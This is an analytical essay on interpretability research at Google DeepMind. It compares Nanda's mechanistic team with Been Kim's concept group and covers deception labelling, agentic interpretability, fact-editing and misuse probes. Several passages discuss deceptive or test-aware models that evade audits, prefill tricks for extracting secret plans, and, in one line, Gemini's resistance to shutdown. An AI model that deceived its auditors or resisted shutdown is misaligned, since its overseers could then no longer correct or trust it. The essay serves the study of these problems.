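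The model may also be role-playing. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that everything was secure, but it also wrote stage directions, beginning "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK's rules would count this answer as dishonest, although writing a lying character's dialogue is not lying. When the team asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, most rated MASK's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it drop the character. Smith and colleagues caution that asking about plausibility may itself make a model suspicious.

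The third reason is that a prompt can change what the model believes. The team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this. Telling it to "pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, which suggests that Gemini was not simply role-playing in the first case. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, its answer was false but honest, and a researcher who compared that answer with what Gemini says about itself elsewhere would wrongly label it a lie.

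One workaround is to look for statements that a model knows to be false, without asking about its intentions. This makes examples easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Another is to label an answer as deceptive if the model writes in its reasoning that it means to deceive. That works fairly well for current models, which are much less capable when they cannot reason in writing. But it labels every case of silent deception as honest, and a detector could get a perfect score on such data by learning only to spot the written intention. Smith and colleagues think the workarounds they examined are worth using but not enough.

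This limits what the mechanistic team could learn from its March 2025 experiment. The team chose harmful requests partly as a step towards detecting deception, and people can label a request by reading it. Nobody can test whether success with harmful requests leads to success with deception until there are good examples of deception. In its December post, Google DeepMind accepts that it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until then.

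### Objections to proxy tasks

Richard Ngo, who writes on AI alignment, objected to the post's way of choosing projects. He thinks that researchers who ask how their work will have an impact within ten years tend to miss important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Ngo later distinguished engineering, which improves models without deeply understanding them, from a scientific approach that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Ambitious interpretability had aimed for the scientific approach. He feared that pragmatic interpretability would not even remain good engineering, and that work on models that behave differently in tests could drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

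Rohin Shah, who helps lead Google DeepMind's safety work, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental improvements, and that people who expect such improvements to reduce the risk from AI should generally favour them. Ngo doubts that they reliably reduce it. Proxy tasks can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether partial measures that work on current models will still work on much more capable ones.

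The team had anticipated some of this, and agreed that undirected research might produce the most important breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much of it to do, but the team thinks that researchers are drawn to such work for its own sake and already do too much of it. At its two-week limit, a researcher deliberately decides whether to continue or try another approach to the same problem. The team's own history partly supports its concern about undirected work. It worked full-time for six to seven months on how a model stores facts about athletes, and did not find the mechanism. A defender of open-ended research could answer that half a year is short for a fundamental problem.

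The post's main example supports Ngo's view more than the team admits. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic began its work on Sonnet 4.5 because it was curious what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. The team attributes his group's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where much is left to find, and doubts that most researchers can copy it.

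Another commenter questioned the choice of tasks. Starting a model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret plan is", works well for extracting secrets from today's models, but future models may be on the lookout for the trick. The commenter therefore preferred models deliberately trained to be aware of it, even if they are artificial. Someone replied that this was acceptable for testing one specific expected behaviour, but doubted that anyone would learn much by exploring an artificial model freely. The commenter largely agreed.

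*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, criticises the approach from the opposite side to Ngo. It argues that researchers can judge their work by how well they understand a model or by how much they improve some measure of its behaviour, and that the second standard will crowd out the first. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of work, and under the team's rules it has to compete with methods that skip that work. The essay therefore expects the surviving projects to be those that beat the baseline, whether or not they taught anyone anything. Its example is a method that Anthropic published in May 2026, which trains Claude to translate its activations into English. Anthropic's researchers warned that the translation may describe things that are not in the activations, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which statement. The essay concludes that researchers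 should commit either to understanding models or to improving the measure.

The team's distinction between the two kinds of project partly answers this. A project that offers an explanation has to make a prediction that could have failed, but it does not have to beat a prompt. The hidden-goal task also shows that a task can measure understanding itself. The essay does not discuss the distinction, and its one example comes from another company. Its worry about incentives is harder to dismiss, because errors and costs are much easier to compare than explanations. The tests of probes for Gemini measured only errors and costs, which are all that matter for a misuse filter.

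## What passed between the groups

Kim and Nanda have published one paper together. dblp's *Been Kim*, a bibliography of her work up to 8 December 2025, lists no other paper she wrote with him, and none she wrote with the rest of the team behind the Gemini probes. The list leaves out the journal versions of both chess studies, so a missing title is weak evidence that people did not collaborate. A joint paper is much stronger evidence that they did, because everyone who signed it endorsed the same text.

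### Conversation as a method

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (June 2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues proposed that language models should help people understand the models. The other co-authors were Nanda, Noah Fiedel and Oyvind Tafjord, all at Google DeepMind. The paper calls the usual methods "inspective" because researchers open the model and examine it. In agentic interpretability, the model also acts as a teacher.

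A method counts as agentic if it "proactively assists human understanding in a multi-turn interactive process" by building a mental model of the user, which helps the user build a better mental model of the language model. A mental model is an internal picture of something, used to reason about it.

The definition has three components. Proactive assistance means that the model offers explanations the user did not ask for, or suggests what to look at next. Multi-turn interaction means that understanding grows over a long exchange. A mutual mental model means that the language model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user learns how the model behaves. The model's record can be as simple as the fact that the user has never heard of gravitational waves, or as elaborate as a written graph of everything she has understood so far. Without it, she would have to repeat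 in every message that she does not know string theory, or the model would have to write very long answers to cover what she might need.

Their main example extends the chess study. A version of AlphaZero built on a language model might identify that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then set puzzles slightly beyond her present ability and answer her questions about them. The grandmasters in the real study saw AlphaZero's moves without explanation and could not ask questions. Another example is a model trained on a software project's whole history, including its failed experiments, which could suggest hypotheses to the developers.

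These examples are hypothetical, and the position paper reports no experiments. It shows what Kim and Nanda agreed to recommend, but it cannot show that the method works. Kim and colleagues also value human understanding for its own sake, not only as a means to debugging or trust. Kim had argued for this since before the merger, and Nanda now endorsed it as a co-author.

### Who should talk and who should inspect

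Kim and colleagues recommend conversation for models that cooperate, and for purposes such as teaching people what a model knows. When the stakes are high and a model may be deceptive, as in an audit for hidden goals, they think inspective methods such as mechanistic interpretability may be a better fit, because a conversation covers only what comes up in it. If a model gives wrong answers only to people named Alice, a user named Ben could talk to it for days without discovering the problem. Researchers who examine the model's internals have at least a chance of finding it, because the mechanism is there whether or not anyone triggers it.

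This division assumes that inspection can be fairly complete, and by 2025 the mechanistic team had little confidence in that. It had already cut back its work on autoencoders. In December, Google DeepMind reported disappointing progress on ambitious reverse engineering. It also reported that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning, which are the cases an auditor would most want to inspect.

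The division also requires knowing beforehand whether a model is deceptive, which the audit is supposed to find out. A cautious user would have to inspect every important model first and talk only to those that passed. The mechanistic team has not kept to the division either, since it investigated Gemini's resistance to shutdown without examining the model's internals.

### Questioning a model during surgery

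One proposal in the joint paper, "open-model surgery", combines the two approaches. Researchers would talk with a model while changing its internals, for example by deleting connections or amplifying activations, and ask it to explain the results. Kim and colleagues compare this to brain surgery on a patient who stays awake and talks so that the surgeon can map important functions.

They think the procedure might also expose a deceptive model, because its explanations would have to fit evidence that the researchers can see for themselves. Even without surgery, keeping up a false story through a long, probing conversation should be hard, and the model might contradict itself.

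An honest model might also give an explanation that conflicts with the evidence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models do not know why they behave as they do, just as native speakers can speak fluently without being able to teach the rules. Suppose researchers patch a model's activations so that its answer to a multiple-choice question changes from B to D, then ask why it chose D. A model that cannot observe its own attention heads will probably read option D and make up a reason. Gemma probably made up its claim that a newly trained word was Ancient Greek in the same way.

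To tell lies from confabulations, researchers would need to know how often honest models give false explanations under the same treatment. That requires models known to be honest and others known to be deceptive, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued later in 2025 that researchers do not have enough clear examples. A deceptive model could also avoid contradiction by saying it does not know, an answer that would be true for most honest models.

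### Testing a conversation

Evaluation is difficult because the user is, in the paper's phrase, "human-entangled-in-the-loop". The user's replies determine what the model explains next, whereas in an ordinary study a person judges a finished explanation. Two users who start from the same prompt may end up with very different explanations. Kim and colleagues therefore expect it to be very hard to repeat results, run controlled comparisons and isolate the effect of a single change.

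They suggest tests for two kinds of goal. If the goal is to improve the model, researchers can measure whether it does better after the conversation. For instance, a model might report that it understands a code base poorly and ask for documentation, and its developers could check whether its code improves once they supply it. If the goal is to learn from the model, the test is prediction. A concept is a function

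*c* = *f(x, y)*

of an input *x* and an output *y*, such as whether the model would judge *y* to be a good answer to *x*. After the conversation, the person sees new examples and guesses *c*, and the researchers compare the guesses with the model's real judgements. When nobody can ask the model for *c* directly, they fall back on a practical result, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

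The differences between users seem less serious than Kim and colleagues suggest. Education researchers handle differences between pupils by assigning them at random to different teaching methods and comparing the averages. A study of explanations could similarly have half the participants talk with the model and half read a fixed explanation, then ask everyone to predict the model's answers to the same new questions. This would require many participants, more than a study of world chess champions could find.

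Kim and colleagues propose using language models in place of human learners during development to save money. Four months later, Hewitt and colleagues, who included three of the five people behind that proposal, found that Gemini shortened its answers when asked for "a lack answer", although most people would not read the request that way. This is a reason for caution, because a model playing the student may understand an explanation that would baffle a person.

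Kim and colleagues also respond to the complaint that a conversation, unlike a saliency map that looks the same to everyone, leaves nothing for other people to examine. They answer that the model can write a summary at the end, which the user helps to correct. Two users could then compare summaries. But the model would be summarising its own claims, so two people who agree about the summary may still both be wrong about the model. The prediction test is a better common reference because it checks what people learned against what the model does.

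Another objection is that a test of improvement measures only improvement, and methods unrelated to interpretability may produce more of it. Kim and colleagues reply that a model's active help can be added to any method. Under the mechanistic team's rules, that help would still have to prove useful, for example by letting developers find a fault sooner than they would without it.

### Kim in the December post

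Google DeepMind's December 2025 post on pragmatic interpretability thanks nine people, including Kim, who had made its points earlier and "influenced our thinking". The acknowledgement does not match names to points, so her contribution can only be guessed. A likely candidate is the demand that researchers test explanations on real tasks. In 2017, Kim and the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez wrote about how to evaluate interpretability, and the joint paper cites them when it calls results on the user's final task critical. Martin Wattenberg, who helped invent TCAV, commented on drafts of the post.

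The post also widened the team's scope. It classifies research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims at understanding.

| | Aims at understanding | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the internals | Reverse engineering of circuits | Probes against misuse; steering a model that recognises tests |
| Leaves the internals alone | Reading the model's written reasoning | Most machine learning |

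The mechanistic team used to work only in the top left cell and now includes every cell except the bottom right in its field. Teaching people through conversation would belong with reading a model's written reasoning, and surgery on open models would belong in the top left. By this definition, nearly everything Kim's group does falls within the mechanistic team's field. The team could have reached this position without her influence, since the main reason it gives is that simple methods succeeded.

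Kim also had an earlier link with Google DeepMind's safety researchers. According to dblp, she co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper from May 2023, the month after the merger, with 20 others. They included Sebastian Farquhar, who later co-wrote the safety team's public summaries, and Allan Dafoe, one of the leaders of the AGI safety group in 2024, but not Nanda.

### Editing facts outside the traced layers

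*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), published three months before the merger, challenged an assumption behind much mechanistic work. It studied the fact-editing technique ROME and tested whether the location of a fact predicts where an edit will succeed. Peter Hase did the work as a student researcher at Google, with Mohit Bansal of the University of North Carolina, Kim, and Asma Ghandeharioun of Google.

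ROME's inventors located facts by causal tracing, which damages an input and then repairs it a piece at a time. In one example, a model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise in the embeddings of "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy sentence again, but at one token and a few adjacent layers they copy in the activations from the clean run. The share of the lost probability that returns is the tracing effect:

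tracing effect = (*p* restored − *p* noisy) / (*p* clean − *p* noisy)

If the copied activations bring "Seattle" back to 0.6, the effect is 0.599/0.922, or 0.65, so those activations carry much of the information about the fact.

An edit tries to make the model believe something false, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Its rewrite score is the share of the possible rise in the false answer's probability that it achieves:

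rewrite score = (*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before)

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly, and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

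Those percentages slightly overstate the case. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so most of the variation presumably comes from the last layer's failures. When nearly every edit succeeds, no measurement could predict much about success. The high scores are better evidence, because edits worked even at layers where tracing had not located the fact.

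Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task step by step to make it resemble tracing. The table shows the five tasks for the fact about the university in Madrid.

| Task | Input | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Restore the answer the model gave to the noisy input |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less probable |
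| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more probable |

They tried each task with ROME, with its successor MEMIT, and with ordinary training restricted to either one layer or five. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation remained unexplained, but the tracing effect accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. It was most useful for fact forcing, which starts from the same noisy input as tracing. Even there, always editing a layer in the early middle of the model would work better than using the tracing results to choose one. The main finding also held on a second dataset, on another model, and with a different way of locating facts.

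Hase and colleagues suggest that a model gathers information about a subject over many layers, so that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing measures where the information travels, while editing measures where a change can take effect. A successful edit at one layer therefore does not reveal which layers the information came from.

The result weakens an inference that many interpretability researchers make. They find a component that seems responsible for some behaviour, alter it, and take the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation. Hase and colleagues point out that this does not show whether the same change would have worked elsewhere in the network, which can be tested by altering other components and comparing the results. They still see value in tracing, which helped to show that the last token of the subject's name matters for recalling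 a fact. They also warn that their findings may not apply to models larger than GPT-J or to knowledge more complex than short factual statements.

Hase and colleagues criticized a method from outside both groups, although the mechanistic team used a close relative, activation patching, on Chinchilla later in 2023. The Chinchilla study used patching to find the heads that carry the answer and did not try to edit the model, so Hase and colleagues' result does not contradict it. Nanda cited their result as a warning in his 2025 interview with Wiblin, which is evidence that the criticism reached the mechanistic team. This is the clearest case of a specific finding passing from Kim's group to his.

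### One classifier, two uses

Concept activation vectors and the probes that guard Gemini both start with a classifier trained on one layer's activations, but the later steps differ.

| Step | Concept activation vector | Gemini probe |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Anything the user can illustrate, such as stripes | A forbidden use, such as help with cyberattacks |
| Examples | Images of the concept and random images | Attacks and harmless requests, some labelled by security experts |
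| Activations | One vector for each image | One vector for each token |
| Classifier | Linear | Linear or a small neural network |
| Part that matters | The direction | The score and a cut-off |
| Use | Measure how the direction affects an output, such as "zebra" | Flag a prompt whose score is above the cut-off |
| Check | Vectors trained on random images | Prompts unlike the training data |

A classifier can filter harmful requests accurately without explaining why the model refuses them. Suppose a layer has two activations, and a linear classifier scores each request as the first plus twice the second, with a cut-off at 6. Two cyberattack requests with activations (4, 3) and (2, 3) score 10 and 8, while two harmless requests with activations (1, 1) and (2, 1) score 3 and 4, so the classifier separates them without error. Suppose a researcher then asks whether the model refuses requests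 because it recognises attacks, and finds that the gradient of the model's tendency to refuse with respect to the two activations is (2, −1). The dot product of this gradient with the classifier's direction, (1, 2), is 2 − 2 = 0, so a small push along that direction does not change the tendency to refuse.

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set. Two versions might perform almost equally well while relying on different directions. A company that only wants to block attacks can ignore this difference and use the better version, but anyone using the probe to explain the model would have to decide which direction, if either, was the model's own concept.

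Designs that are harder to interpret also did better at detection. Switching from the linear probe to the best design cut the weighted error from 0.064 to 0.025, while choosing the best starting point usually cut it by only about 0.003. The selected probe includes a small neural network, so it no longer has a single direction that could represent a concept.

Both groups probably took probes from the same earlier research, so their similar recipes do not show that the mechanistic team borrowed from Kim. Kramár and colleagues credit linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, which is older than TCAV, and Hewitt and colleagues cite the same paper when they mention probes. The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is older still. Hase and colleagues trace it to research on word vectors and list TCAV among the later work.

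### Tools that stayed on one side

Gemma Scope seems to have reached the concept group only indirectly. Neither its name nor the term "sparse autoencoder" appears in the titles that dblp lists for Kim, although a paper can use a tool without naming it in the title. This is partly because of timing. Hewitt and colleagues ran their October 2025 experiments on Gemma 3, and the mechanistic team released its autoencoders for that family two months later. Hewitt and colleagues also took a different approach, proposing new words as a way to communicate with a model as people do with one another. They describe autoencoders, steering vectors and probes as "external interventions" in a network's computations.

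Hewitt and colleagues, however, borrowed their concepts from AxBench, which had taken them from descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents, so their new word for islands goes back to one of the mechanistic team's autoencoders. In the other direction, the team at Bristol tested autoencoders on randomised models, the kind of control that Kim had helped to introduce for saliency maps. Both ideas passed through a university, even though the two groups work for the same company.

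Gemma Scope 2 would allow a more direct exchange. Researchers could put a trained word such as "~short" into a prompt for Gemma 3 and see which latents become active. This would describe the word without relying on the model's own account of it. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training can make a new embedding unusually long, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may handle such a vector badly. They also trained some embeddings with a penalty that keeps the length near 1, and those would suit the test better.

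The mechanistic team does not seem to have taken up the concept group's studies of human learners, though it may have run one that attracted less attention. When people took part in its main studies, they acted as judges. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, had raters assess how interpretable the latents were, but did not test whether the latents helped anyone predict what Gemma would do. The hidden-goal exercise that the team praises comes close to a study of learners, but Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran it, and the participants were researchers searching for a secret rather than people learning a new idea.

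The December post takes up a version of Kim's problem, which is how people can understand a system that knows more than they do. It suggests that researchers simulate this situation today by not reading a model's outputs themselves and showing them only to a weaker model. Kim's answer is to teach the person, whereas a researcher could succeed at the mechanistic team's exercise without learning anything the stronger model knows.
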